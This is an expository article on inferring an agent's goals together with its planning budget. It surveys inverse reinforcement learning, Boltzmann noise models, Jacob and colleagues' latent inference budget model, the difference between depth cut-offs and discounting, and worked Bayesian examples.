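# Estimating How Far an Agent Plans Together with What It Wants

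## Goals, planners and limits on thinking

Inferring an agent's goals together with its depth of planning is a problem in machine learning and cognitive science. An observer watches an agent (a person, an animal or a computer program) and tries to work out both what it wants and how much it thinks before it acts. Most methods estimate only the agent's goals and assume that it thought thoroughly. This assumption causes errors when an agent stops thinking early on a hard problem, because its choice can then look like a change in its goals.

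*Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) gives a small example of this. An agent in a maze walks to a blue star. In a second maze it could reach either a blue star or an orange one, and it walks to the orange one, so it seems to like orange better. The third maze differs from the second only in that the way to the orange star is harder to find. The best route is just as long, but this time the agent walks to the blue star. An agent that always found the best route would never make all three walks, whatever it wanted, but an agent that can examine only a limited number of positions ahead might well do so.

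A state is the situation the agent is in, here its position in the maze, and an action is a move it can make, such as a step north or east. A reward function represents what the agent wants by assigning numbers to states, actions or outcomes, for instance 3 to the orange star and 2 to the blue one. A policy is the rule, possibly random, by which the agent picks an action in each state. With enough observations, an observer can estimate the policy by counting how often the agent takes each action in each state, but counting does not reveal the reward function.

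*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) uses the term "planner" for whatever turns an agent's reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the agent's rationality, biases and limits. The limit that matters in the mazes is the computational budget, β, which is how much computation the planner may do before the agent acts. Suppose the planner can check twenty positions, and finding the orange star takes ten checks in the second maze but forty in the third, which has more side passages. The planner finds both stars in the second maze and picks orange, but it finds only the blue star in the third, so the agent goes to that one. Jacob and colleagues write the resulting policy as π(a | s; R, β), the probability of action a in state s for an agent with reward function R and budget β. The observer sees the states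 and actions and wants to infer R and β.

### Working backwards from behaviour to reward

Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring a reward function from observed behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a known reward function and looks for a policy that collects as much reward as possible. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell stated the inverse problem as extracting a reward function from optimal behaviour. They also saw that the answer is rarely unique, since many reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal.

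Copying an agent's policy is easier than inferring its reward function, but the copy holds only for the circumstances in which it was made. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) gives an example from economics, which has a parallel tradition of work on the same problem. Denmark's tax on new cars has long been very high and has varied little, so past behaviour offers almost no direct evidence of what drivers would do under a lower tax. Economists instead used the choices car owners made under the high tax to estimate what those owners wanted, then computed what people with the same wants would do under other rates.

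To infer reward from behaviour, though, the observer must assume something about the planner. Observers usually assume that the agent plans fully, with or without some noise in its choices. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reports that most algorithms assume the agent either is optimal or follows one of two standard models of noisy optimality. More recently, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard method as assuming that a person adds up reward over all future steps and then chooses with some randomness.

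Economists justify the noise, as Rawat and Rust explain, by assuming that a person always chooses the best action but responds to circumstances the observer cannot see. For example, a driver who takes the slower road today may have a parcel to drop off. Such choices look random to the observer, and the mathematics is nearly the same as for an agent that makes random errors. Neither explanation allows for a planner that ran out of time.

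### The Boltzmann model and search difficulty

The most common way to add noise is the Boltzmann model, in which better actions are exponentially more likely. For each action a in state s, let Q(s, a) be the total reward the agent can expect if it takes a and acts as well as possible from then on. In most applications later rewards count for less: a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies reward once for each step of delay. The probability of the action is then

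P(a | s) = exp(β_temp · Q(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β_temp · Q(s, b)),

where the sum runs over all the actions b open to the agent. The single parameter β_temp sets how noisy the choice is. Many papers write it as plain β, which invites confusion with the budget, and the two are different things: β_temp measures how reliably the agent picks the action with the higher value, and the budget measures how much work it does to find the values.

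Suppose an agent at a fork can go to either the orange star (worth 3) or the blue star (worth 2), with no discounting. With β_temp = 1, the agent heads for orange with probability e³ / (e³ + e²), or about 73 percent. The probability rises to 95 percent with β_temp = 3 and falls to 50 percent with β_temp = 0. *To build a better AI helper*, an account of Jacob and colleagues' work from MIT's electrical engineering and computer science department, describes noise models in the same way, with the example of an agent that makes the correct choice 95 percent of the time instead of always.

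The formula contains only the values of the actions, which are the same in the second and third mazes because the best routes cost the same. With β_temp = 1, the model therefore gives a 73 percent chance of orange in each. According to Jacob and colleagues, the fault is that the probability of an action depends on its true value but not on the effort needed to find that value.

Adjusting the noise, the rewards or the discount factor does not make the model fit the agent's choices. Assuming a noisier agent in the third maze can at most make orange and blue equally likely, so blue never becomes the more likely choice as long as orange is worth more. Making blue worth more than orange would fit the third maze but not the second. Lowering the discount factor does not help because the delays are equal. A maze with more side passages has more junctions where the agent could make a mistake, but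 the better direction is still the more likely choice at each one.

A single walk to the blue star would prove little, because a Boltzmann agent with β_temp = 1 makes that choice 27 percent of the time by accident. The failure shows up when the choices are repeated. If the agent faces each maze ten times, and goes to orange nine times in the second and to blue nine times in the third, it has chosen orange in ten of those twenty runs. A Boltzmann model with one noise level has to give orange the same probability in both mazes. Its best fit is one half, which implies that the agent does not care which star it gets. A model that could give orange 90 percent in the second maze and 10 percent in the third would make the same twenty choices about 1,600 times more probable. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that repeated mistakes of the same kind distort the inferred reward in this way if the observer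 assumes noisy rationality.

Skalse and Abate's other noisy model, maximal causal entropy, comes a little closer to limited thinking. It adds to the reward a bonus for acting unpredictably, so the agent tends to avoid plans that one slip would ruin. They give the example of a traveller who takes a direct train, although a route with several changes would be slightly faster if every connection worked. A person with limited patience might plausibly do the same. But the agent chooses based on the harm a slip would do, which it still works out over its entire future. That harm is different from the difficulty of finding a plan, since the orange star could be very hard to find but quite safe to walk to.

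The same kind of failure occurs in simulated driving. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) describes a test with a simulated driver that had limited attention rather than limited search. The researchers generated 100 trajectories from this driver and fitted them with a mixture of rewards, Boltzmann noise, purely random choices and discounting. Even the best fit did not capture how the driver behaved. The researchers chose the scenario to demonstrate this failure, so the test does not show how often it happens, only that a flexible enough reward function will not always make up for a wrong model of the planner.

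Jacob and colleagues' latent inference budget model (L-IBM) treats an agent's planning budget as an unknown and fits a distribution over budgets together with the reward.

### What an estimate of the budget is for

One use is to infer the right goal from a plan that failed. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, built a maze with locked doors, single-use keys and three coloured gems. In one example, the agent wants the blue gem, which lies behind more than one door. It uses its only key on the first door because that brings it closer, not realizing that it should have collected two other keys first, and can no longer reach the gem. An observer who assumes the agent is a competent planner has trouble inferring its goal, because no competent planner who wanted the blue gem would have used the key that way.

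Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' observer assumes instead that the agent searches a limited number of states, carries out the partial plan it has found, and then plans again. It drops the red gem as a candidate when the agent walks past the door that leads there, and infers that the goal is the blue gem when the agent wastes its key. This addresses only half of the joint problem, because the observer infers the goal but takes the typical size of the search budget as given. It does show that allowing for a limited budget can help an observer infer the goal even when the agent makes a mistake.

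In this maze, the budget-limited observer was better than a method based on Boltzmann noise at inferring the goal early in a walk, but not later. A quarter of the way through, it ranked the true gem first in 74 percent of cases, against 44 percent for the Boltzmann method. Three quarters of the way through, it was still at 74 percent and the Boltzmann method had reached 80. (The researchers had shown the Boltzmann method the walks in advance. Without this help, it did no better than chance.) Over ten walks, six of them flawed or failed, the budget-limited observer's guesses correlated with people's at 0.89, and the Boltzmann method's at 0.51. Only eight people took part, so the exact figures deserve little weight. Part of the gap arose when an agent turned back to fetch a key it had missed. People switched their guess to a different gem, but the Boltzmann method did not, because under random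 noise an agent is fairly likely to undo its own steps.

*Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021) cites evidence that 18-month-old infants take others' errors into account when they infer goals, and can offer help as a result. The paper also adds two kinds of mistake unrelated to planning, since an agent may confuse its goal with a similar one or carry out an action it never planned. An observer who attributes every mistake to a short planning budget will therefore underestimate that budget.

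An estimate of the budget can also help to predict the next mistake. If the agent in the maze examines about twenty positions, an observer can look at a new maze and predict whether it will miss the orange star. Jacob, quoted by MIT EECS, says a machine that predicts an error could step in and offer a better way, or adapt to the weaknesses of the person it works with. *Chessformer* (2026) presents a system that predicts human chess moves from the position and the players' ratings, and its listed applications include capturing natural mistakes and providing input to tutoring systems. With an estimate of the budget as well, a tutor could tell whether a pupil stopped calculating too soon or misjudged a position that the calculation did reach, two mistakes that call for different lessons.

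Jacob and colleagues suggest that, in the third maze, someone who knew the agent's budget could tell it at the start to move right and leave the rest to the agent. An observer who had concluded that the agent prefers blue would see no reason to give this hint. The researchers did not test the hint.

The closest thing to a test concerns memory rather than planning. *More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) simulated users who had to look at an object, remember it, and walk to the matching end of a T-shaped corridor. An assistant estimated how quickly each user forgot from the user's movements. It could then do nothing, give a reminder for a small penalty, or recommend a move for a larger one. It learned to leave users with good memories mostly alone, to give moderately forgetful users many more reminders and some direct advice, and to tell the most forgetful users where to go, because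 they would immediately forget a reminder. This is good evidence that knowing a user's specific limit, rather than just knowing that the user makes mistakes, changes which help is worth giving. It is weaker evidence about people, because the simulated users forgot in exactly the way the assistant assumed.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that the ability to infer goals can also be used for manipulation and surveillance. An estimate of where someone stops thinking ahead would be as useful for exploiting the resulting mistake as for preventing it.

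Two doubts apply to all of these uses. One is whether an agent's behaviour is enough to tell its budget apart from its reward. Without the second maze, the walk to the blue star in the third would fit either an agent with a small budget that likes orange or an agent that thinks everything through and likes blue. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that, in general, several pairs of reward function and planning process can generate the same behaviour. A helper that picked the wrong pair would guide the agent to the wrong star.

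The other doubt is whether a planning budget inferred from one task applies to another. MIT EECS describes the estimate as a guide to how the agent will react to a similar problem, which leaves open how similar the problem has to be. Someone who plans six moves ahead in chess may look barely two seconds ahead in traffic, so a driving aid that relied on the chess estimate could greatly overestimate how far ahead they plan.

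## Choosing a planner and a measure of its budget

To estimate an agent's budget, a modeller must first choose a planning procedure to attribute to the agent and a unit for measuring its limit. The estimate is meaningful only relative to that procedure. For example, a planner that looks five steps ahead and ignores everything later is very different from one that also makes a good guess about what follows.

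### What the budget counts

The simplest unit is planning depth, the number of steps the agent looks ahead. Jacob and colleagues use it in their maze experiment, where the agent compares the endpoints of every path of β moves. Depth is easy to interpret because a modeler can often convert it into metres of road or seconds of driving. But the same depth can require very different amounts of computation. Looking three moves ahead means considering 27 sequences if every position has three possible moves, and 27,000 if every position has thirty, as chess positions often do.

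Depth alone also cannot explain why the agent switches to the blue star in the third maze, because the orange star is no more steps away there than in the second. Explaining the switch requires a budget that counts the positions the planner examines, usually called nodes.

For chess, Jacob and colleagues model the player with Monte Carlo tree search and measure the budget in nodes, the positions the search adds to its tree of possible continuations. It adds them one at a time, mostly along moves that have turned out well so far or that human players tend to choose. A search with 100 nodes can therefore look many moves ahead along one promising line and barely examine the others, which a single depth cannot describe. But the estimated budget depends on how well the search chooses which positions to examine. If the simulated player is better at picking out promising moves than the real player,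 it needs fewer nodes to match the real player's moves, and the estimate is too low.

When the outcome depends on other people, the budget can count rounds of reasoning about them. In Jacob and colleagues' model of language, a speaker with a budget of one chooses words by predicting how a listener who takes them literally would respond. Further rounds add a listener who anticipates that speaker, and so on. *MA-UITD* (2026), which presents a method for inferring the rewards of interacting agents, explains that an agent moving at the same time as others needs a belief about what they will do, and that limited reasoning restricts this belief without changing the form of the reward. For example, a driver who wants to cross a narrow bridge quickly and safely may wait if she assumes that the oncoming car will keep going, but push ahead if she expects its driver to react to her.

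Some modellers use a lower discount factor to stand in for a limited budget. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, describe two models of short-sightedness. One lowers the discount factor, and the other counts reward for h steps and ignores all later reward. Discounting is convenient because standard algorithms already contain a discount factor, which the modeller can adjust smoothly. But it doesn't save the agent any work because, as Kim and colleagues point out, a planner with a low discount factor still looks infinitely far ahead and only gives distant rewards less weight.

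### How a cut-off differs from a discount

If steps are numbered from 0, a planner with depth h adds up the rewards at steps 0 to h − 1 and ignores later ones. A discounting planner multiplies the reward at step k by γ^k, where γ is the discount factor. Kim and colleagues prove that no discount factor can reproduce the weights of a cut-off, even if the modeller also multiplies all the rewards by a positive constant c, because c·γ^k is greater than zero at every step, while the cut-off gives a weight of zero from step h onwards.

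Different weights do not always lead to different choices. Suppose an agent at a fork can have a reward of 1 at step 2 or a reward of 5 at step 6. For this choice and two variations on it, the table compares a planner that cuts off at h = 3, without discounting, with two planners that discount. The numbers in brackets are the values each planner gives to the near and the distant reward.

| Choice | Cut-off, h = 3 | Discount 0.5 | Discount 0.9 |
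|---|---|---|---|
| 1 at step 2, or 5 at step 6 | near (1 and 0) | near (0.25 and 0.08) | distant (0.81 and 2.66) |
| 1 at step 2, or 20 at step 6 | near (1 and 0) | distant (0.25 and 0.31) | distant (0.81 and 10.63) |
| 1 at step 3, or 5 at step 7 | no preference (0 and 0) | near (0.13 and 0.04) | distant (0.73 and 2.39) |

In the original choice, the cut-off and the discount of 0.5 both lead to the near reward, so an observer could not tell them apart. The same is true of any discount below about 0.67, the point at which 5 × γ⁴ equals 1. Raising the distant reward above 16 distinguishes the two models, because the planner with a discount of 0.5 then switches to it, while a planner that stops counting after step 2 ignores any reward at step 6. Delaying both rewards by a step also distinguishes them, because the cut-off planner then counts neither reward and has to guess.

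A cut-off can reverse a preference. With h = 7, the planner counts both rewards in the original choice and chooses the 5. If both rewards come one step later, the 5 is out of range and the planner chooses the 1. A fixed discount cannot produce this reversal, because the extra step multiplies both values by the same number.

Discounting makes more sense as a stand-in for limited depth if the agent's depth varies at random. In *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012) studied how people plan short sequences of moves. In one of their models, the search stops with a fixed probability p at each step and ignores any rewards it hasn't reached. Averaging over all possible searches gives a reward k steps away a weight of (1 − p)^k, exactly as a discount factor of 1 − p would. They used this average because considering every way of cutting the tree would have taken far too long.

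But an agent that searches once and then acts behaves differently from the average. Suppose p = 0.5, the choice is between 1 at step 2 and 20 at step 6, and the search stops at the same depth on both sides. The average always favours the 20. A single search reaches the 20 only once in 64 tries, finds only the 1 in another 15, and finds neither in the remaining 48. If the agent guesses when it finds neither, it takes the 20 about 39 percent of the time overall.

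### What the planner assumes beyond the cut-off

A planner that stops at depth h has to assign a value to the positions where it stops. MacGlashan and Littman (2015) set this value to zero in *Between Imitation and Intention Learning*. This adds nothing further to estimate, but they note that if only a distant goal carries a reward, the planner behaves randomly until the goal is within h steps. This describes people poorly, since someone can head across a city towards a station without having planned every turn.

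An evaluation function gives such positions a rough value instead. The one in Jacob and colleagues' maze experiment is

V(s) = Σ_i R_i · exp(−d_i · R_i) / Σ_i exp(−d_i · R_i),

where R_i is the reward at exit i and d_i is the distance to it in moves, ignoring walls. This is a weighted average of the rewards in which nearer exits count for more. Because the function ignores walls, it can draw an agent into a dead end right next to an exit, and a deeper search corrects the mistake. It also has a less obvious bias. The reward multiplies the distance in the exponent, so a valuable exit loses influence with distance faster than a poor one. With an orange star worth 3 and a blue star worth 2, both two moves away, the formula gives about 2.1, close to the value of the blue star alone. Another evaluation function would make different mistakes, and a modeller who used it could infer a different depth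 from the same walks.

A planner with a good evaluation function can complete a long journey while searching only a short distance ahead. *Model Predictive Adversarial Imitation Learning for Planning from Observation* (Han, Bao and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated vehicle whose planner looked at most three metres ahead and then added a learned estimate of the reward still to come. The vehicle could still reach its goal on journeys up to fifteen times as long as this horizon. An observer who assumed that it placed no value on anything beyond the horizon might conclude that it looked 45 metres ahead.

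Kim and colleagues, who also use learned estimates, show that if the estimate at the cut-off were exactly right, the expected advantage of each action would be the same at every depth, and behaviour would contain no information about depth. Depth matters in their model only because the estimates are imperfect. A small inferred depth may therefore mean that the agent's estimates are good, or that the modeller has assumed they are better than they are.

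A third possibility is to use a fast planner beyond the horizon. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, Abueg and colleagues, 2023) uses a shortest-path algorithm to find the best route from the horizon to the destination, so the planner takes the destination into account whatever the horizon. The horizon sets how many steps the model treats as noisy choices between alternatives before it follows the single best route. This suits a driver who knows the way, but it makes the horizon a poor measure of how far ahead the driver can plan.

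The choice between a reward of 1 at step 2 and a reward of 5 at step 6 shows how much these assumptions matter. Suppose the observer knows the rewards, and the agent chooses without noise and does not discount within its search. Suppose also that the evaluation function halves a reward for each step it lies past the last step counted.

| Value beyond the cut-off | Depths that lead to the 5 | Depths that lead to the 1 |
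|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7 or more | 3 to 6 |
| Evaluation function that halves rewards at each step | 5 or more | 1 to 4 |
| Exact route from a cheap planner | any | none |

If the agent goes for the 5, the observer infers a depth of at least seven, at least five, or nothing about depth, depending on the assumption. A planner with a depth of one or two that gives no value to later rewards has to guess, so it could also reach the 5 by luck. If the agent goes for the 1, no depth of the exact planner fits, so the observer has to attribute the choice to noise or conclude that the rewards are different.

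The evidence about which assumption suits people is mixed. Huys and colleagues tested a version of their model that estimated the value of the cut-off part of the tree from a state's average value in past experience. This version did not improve the fit enough to justify the added complexity, so they kept the value at zero. But in their task, what a state led to depended on how many moves remained, so its average value was a poor guide. Kim and colleagues follow an earlier model of human planning that uses values learned from past outcomes to estimate the cut-off part. For tasks that people know well, such as driving or chess, an evaluation function seems more plausible.

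### One budget, a distribution, or a budget for each situation

The simplest model gives each agent a single budget. It needs the least data and predicts that an agent that missed a reward six steps away will miss the next one at that distance too. A single budget fairly describes a computer program with a fixed search limit, but there is good reason to doubt that it describes people. Kim and colleagues cite experiments in which people planned less deeply under time pressure and adjusted their depth to the task.

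Jacob and colleagues instead have the agent draw a budget at each move from a distribution that belongs to that agent or to a group, such as chess players of similar strength. The budget can then vary without the modeller having to explain why. But fitting one distribution to a whole group doesn't show whether the players differ from each other or each player varies from move to move. If half the players always look two moves ahead and half always look ten, the group has the same distribution as one in which every player switches between two and ten at random. The difference matters to a tutor, who would want to know whether a pupil always stops early or only sometimes does. Fitting a separate distribution to each pupil would answer this, but it requires many more observations of each one.

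Kim and colleagues make the distribution depend on the state, so that a pedestrian can look further ahead in the middle of the road than on the pavement. All the depths share one reward function, so within the model a change in behaviour cannot come from a change in what the person wants. However, a modeller free to choose any depth for any state could explain every choice of the 1 by a depth of three and every choice of the 5 by a depth of seven, and would learn nothing. A model like this is credible only if it predicts choices that were not used to fit it, so Kim and colleagues tested theirs on episodes they had held back.

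### Branches that people stop following

Even a depth that varies with the state assumes that the agent looks equally far along every path, but Huys and colleagues found that people do not. Their 46 volunteers moved between six boxes on a screen, with two possible moves from each box, and had to plan sequences of two to eight moves. Each move gained or lost a fixed amount, and the researchers trained the volunteers until they knew where every move led. Most amounts were small, but one gain was 140 pence, and some moves lost 70, 100 or 140 pence, depending on the group.

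The researchers suspected that people stop thinking about a path as soon as it involves a large loss. This is a form of pruning, or leaving branches of the decision tree unexamined. A path that loses 100 pence and then gains 140 leaves the player 40 pence ahead, but someone who stops at the loss never considers the gain. To test this idea, the researchers gave their model two stopping probabilities, one for large losses and one for all other moves. If the probability of stopping at the large loss is 0.2, the path looks attractive because its value is −100 + 0.8 × 140 = 12 pence, but at 0.5 its value falls to −30 pence and it looks bad.

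A model that searched the whole tree gave the higher value to the chosen move in 77 percent of choices. Adding a single stopping probability improved the fit, and using separate probabilities for stopping after a large loss and stopping elsewhere improved it again. The best model also included a learned attraction to boxes that had led to rewards, and it matched 91 percent of choices. The estimated probability of stopping was higher after a large loss than elsewhere in 40 of the 46 volunteers. The probability of stopping after a large loss also rose with mild symptoms of depression, while the general stopping probability did not, which is further evidence that the two are separate limits.

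The researchers conclude that pruning is closer to a reflex than to a decision about where to direct effort. In the group with losses of 140 pence, pruning cost nothing, because an equally good path always avoided the loss. In the other two groups it cost money, most of all where the loss was 70 pence, yet people there were no less likely to prune. If the researchers are right, a model that allocates the budget wherever it would be most useful will be wrong about these people too.

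Loss aversion, which means disliking losses more than liking equal gains, could produce the same choices as pruning. Suppose a path has a loss of 100 followed by a gain of 140. Someone who treats the loss as 240 and plans to the end values the path at −240 + 140 = −100, the same as someone who stops planning at the loss. To separate the two explanations, Huys and colleagues fitted a separate weight to each size of gain and loss. People weighed the large losses about 1.4 times as heavily as the large gain, but adding separate pruning after losses still improved the fit, so a change in the reward function alone did not fully explain their choices.

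A single depth fitted to these volunteers would be too shallow for the harmless branches, where it would predict too many mistakes, and too deep for the branches with large losses, where it would miss systematic mistakes. Counting nodes would not fix this by itself, because the number of nodes does not determine which branches the planner explores.

### When the agent plans in some other way

If the agent's real procedure is outside the family the modeller chose, the fit will still return a reward and a budget, and both can be wrong. Suppose an agent plans only h = 3 steps ahead and takes the reward of 1 at step 2 over the reward of 5 at step 6. An observer who assumes full planning with a discount of 0.9 will conclude that the distant reward is worth at most 1 / 0.9⁴, or about 1.5, when it is actually worth 5. The observer would expect the agent to pass up the 5 even when it was close by,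 but the agent would take it as soon as it came within three steps.

A modeller can also make the opposite error and assume that the agent plans less far ahead than it does. MacGlashan and Littman describe fitting a one-step horizon to an agent that plans all the way to its goal. The fit can still reproduce the agent's behaviour by rewarding each step in the right direction, so the inferred reward resembles the agent's value function (the total reward it can expect from each position). Ordinary squares near the goal then appear desirable in themselves. The model has both the budget and the reward wrong, but it predicts well as long as the surroundings stay the same.

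MacGlashan and Littman tested how models with different planning horizons perform when the surroundings change. They fitted the models to four optimal walks through a grid of coloured squares, in which blue was the goal and three other colours were obstacles. They then ran each model from two new starting points and, in a third test, with the goal in a new place. The model with a horizon of 45 steps, long enough to find the goal, hit no obstacles. With a horizon of six, the model always reached the goal but hit one or two obstacles, and with a horizon of one it hit two or three. With no lookahead, it never reached the goal. The reward could depend on the distance to the nearest square of each colour, which helped the short-horizon models because such a reward moves with the goal. A reward attached to particular squares would have kept leading them to the old place.

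Some behaviour does not come from planning. In Huys and colleagues' task, one box usually led to a gain of 140 pence, but moving to it cost 20. With one move left, there was no time to collect the gain, and the alternative move paid 20. People still moved to the costly box about 40 percent of the time. Even a planner with a depth of one would have chosen the better move, so no estimate of depth can explain this mistake. The researchers' best model explains it by including a learned attraction to the box. Without that term, a modeller would have to attribute the mistake to noise or conclude that people liked the box for its own sake.

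Researchers disagree somewhat about how much damage a wrong family does in general. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) works out how far an agent may depart from each standard model before the inferred reward goes wrong. Their later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), concludes that very mild departures can lead to very large errors. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reach a similar result for the worst case in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. For any set of observed actions in a task with continuous actions, they construct an agent that behaves almost exactly as the model assumes but whose inferred reward has a squared error more than half the largest possible. The construction is artificial, since it alters the agent's behaviour at precisely the actions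 the observer happened to see.

Hong and colleagues prove a more optimistic result for ordinary cases. The expected squared error in the reward is at most 2/c times the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the agent's real and assumed choice probabilities. The constant c describes how sharply the log-probability of each action curves as the reward changes, and it must be greater than zero in every state. A cut-off breaks this condition. Raising the reward at step 6 does not change the choices of an agent with h = 3, so there is no curvature and the guarantee does not apply. The theorem therefore gives little assurance to a modeller who has mistaken a cut-off for a discount.

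Their experiments have a similar limitation, since in both the modeller could make the assumed model correct by adjusting one number. In one, simulated agents could stop at a nearby reward of 1 or continue to a larger one, and the error in the inferred reward grew gradually as the agents' real discount moved away from the assumed one. In the other, ten people landed a simulated spacecraft, and the assumed model blended an almost optimal policy with one learned from their play. The inferred reward became more accurate as the share of human play in the model increased. If an agent plans with a cut-off, no discount will make the model correct, and the modeller may need to change the planner itself.

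## Fitting the budget and the reward together

After a modeller chooses a planner and a unit for its budget, the reward and the budget are still unknown, and the estimate of each depends on the other. The latent inference budget model (L-IBM) of Jacob and colleagues therefore estimates both jointly from the same actions.

### The model and its objective

The model describes how each action comes about:

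1. Agent i has its own distribution over budgets, p(β | η_i). The parameters η_i can simply be a list of probabilities, such as 70 percent for a budget of two and 30 percent for a budget of four.
2. At each timestep, the agent draws a budget β from this distribution.
3. The planner runs until it has used up β, and the agent then chooses action a with probability π(a | s; R_θ, β).

Here θ stands for the numbers that define the reward function. In the maze experiment there are five of them, one for the value of each exit. The observer sees the action but not the budget behind it, so the model averages over all the budgets the agent might have drawn:

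P(a | s) = Σ_β p(β | η_i) · π(a | s; R_θ, β).

Fitting the model means finding the θ and η that make the observed actions as probable as possible. The objective is

max over θ and η of Σ_i Σ_τ Σ_(s,a) log [ Σ_β p(β | η_i) · π(a | s; R_θ, β) ],

where the outer sums run over the agents, the trajectories τ of each agent, and the steps of each trajectory. Jacob and colleagues call this maximum a posteriori inference, which normally also weights parameters by how plausible they were in advance. Their objective contains no such weights, so in effect it is maximum likelihood. Note that η has a subscript i and θ does not. All the agents share one reward function, and only their budgets differ.

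The researchers maximize the objective with a gradient method, which repeatedly adjusts the parameters to increase it. Each action affects the reward estimate mostly through the budgets that make that action likely. Suppose budgets of two and four are equally likely, and the observed action has a probability of 0.731 under the first and 0.119 under the second. The probability that a two-step planner chose the action is then 0.731 / (0.731 + 0.119) = 0.86, or 86 percent. The next adjustment to θ therefore depends mainly on which rewards would lead a two-step planner to choose that action, while the adjustment to η makes a budget of two more likely.

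### Scoring every budget in one run

The sum over β seems to take a lot of computation, because it uses the planner's choice probabilities at every possible budget for every observed state. If the budget counts nodes and goes up to 100, running the planner separately for each budget takes 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050 steps per state.

The L-IBM avoids this by using an anytime algorithm, which a user can stop after any step and still get an answer. In the definition that Jacob and colleagues use, the algorithm produces a sequence of intermediate results f_1, f_2, …, f_t. It computes each result from the one before in constant time, and each is enough to choose an action. A planner that reaches f_100 has already computed f_1 to f_99, so the modeller can get the choice probabilities for all 100 budgets from one run of 100 steps. Apart from the small amount of work needed to read off those probabilities,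 scoring every budget up to n takes no more work than running the planner to n.

For example, the maze planner's intermediate result is the set of positions it has reached from each possible first move, together with their values. To go one step deeper, it adds the unexplored neighbours of those positions.

This step does not take constant time if the number of new positions grows with depth. The single run still takes no longer than the deepest search, but it saves less time compared with separate runs. If every position leads to three new ones, the deepest search accounts for most of the computation, and separate runs would take only about one and a half times as long as a single run. The saving is largest when the budget counts nodes.

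The argument also requires that a short search be identical to the first part of a longer one. Someone who knows they have ten seconds to decide may search differently from the start than someone who has a minute. A planner that divided up its budget in advance would also search differently depending on the budget, so the modeller would have to run it separately for each one.

### A worked example with two exits

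Suppose an agent can leave a maze by a blue exit or an orange one. One exit is worth 3 and the other 1, but the observer does not know which is which. The agent looks either two or four steps ahead, and any exit beyond that range counts as 0. It chooses between the exits with the Boltzmann formula and β_temp = 1. This gives four hypotheses, which the observer initially considers equally likely.

In trial 1, the blue exit is two steps away and the orange exit is four, and the agent goes to blue. If orange is worth more and β = 2, the agent compares 1 for blue with 0 for orange, because it can't see four steps ahead. It chooses blue with probability e¹ / (e¹ + e⁰) = 0.731. If β = 4, it compares 1 with 3, and the probability of blue falls to 0.119. If blue is worth more, the probability of blue is 0.953 for β = 2 and 0.881 for β = 4.

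In trial 2, both exits are two steps away, and the agent goes to orange. The budget makes no difference here because both exits are in range under either budget. The probability of this choice is 0.881 if orange is worth more and 0.119 if blue is. The posterior probability of each hypothesis given both choices is the product of the two choices' probabilities under that hypothesis, divided by the sum of these products across all hypotheses, 0.967.

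| Hypothesis | Trial 1, goes to blue | Trial 2, goes to orange | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orange worth more, β = 2 | 0.731 | 0.881 | 0.644 | 0.67 |
| Orange worth more, β = 4 | 0.119 | 0.881 | 0.105 | 0.11 |
| Blue worth more, β = 2 | 0.953 | 0.119 | 0.114 | 0.12 |
| Blue worth more, β = 4 | 0.881 | 0.119 | 0.105 | 0.11 |

After trial 1 alone, the observer would have given a 68 percent chance that blue is worth more. After trial 2, the observer gives a 77 percent chance that orange is worth more. An observer who assumed from the start that the agent looks four steps ahead would consider only the two hypotheses with β = 4. These have equal products, so that observer would learn nothing about which exit the agent prefers.

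Trial 2 also changes the estimate of the budget, although both budgets predict the agent's choice in that trial equally well. The probability that β = 2 rises from 63 percent after trial 1 to 78 percent after trial 2, because trial 2 suggests that the agent likes orange. An agent that likes orange would probably have gone there in trial 1 if it had seen orange.

The L-IBM would handle these two choices a little differently, by searching for the single best θ and η. Its best fit would be that orange is worth more and the budget is always two, which is the top row of the table. The result would not show that the other three rows together still have a third of the probability. This omission matters a great deal with two choices, but hardly at all with thousands, as long as those are varied enough to rule out the alternatives.

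The example also gives the agent one budget for both trials, while the L-IBM draws a new one at every step. Suppose orange is worth more, both budgets are equally likely, and the agent faces the layout of trial 1 twice. An agent that keeps its budget goes to blue both times with probability 0.27, and to blue and then orange with probability 0.15. If the agent draws a new budget for the second trial, these probabilities become 0.18 and 0.24. A fixed budget therefore better fits a person who is consistently short-sighted, and a redrawn budget better fits one who switches.

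The fitted distribution and the posterior therefore measure different things. If orange were known to be worth more, and the agent faced the layout of trial 1 many times and went to blue in 60 percent of cases, the L-IBM would estimate that the agent draws a budget of two 79 percent of the time. That estimate describes variation in the agent's planning. The 78 percent in the worked example describes an observer's uncertainty about an agent that always plans with the same budget.

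Drawing a new budget at every step also means that an agent can lose sight of its goal in the middle of a walk, whereas people usually remember where they were going. The agent could draw a budget of four, see the orange exit and set off towards it, then draw a two and no longer see the exit.

### Preferences and look-ahead in Bayesian models

Earlier researchers had already treated the planner's limits as something to infer. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, infer an agent's preferences together with its beliefs, the noise in its choices and the way it discounts the future. They consider agents that do not discount and agents that discount hyperbolically, dividing a reward d steps away by 1 + kd. With k = 1 and steps of a day, such an agent takes $100 now over $110 tomorrow, but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. (A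 cut-off produces the opposite reversal.)

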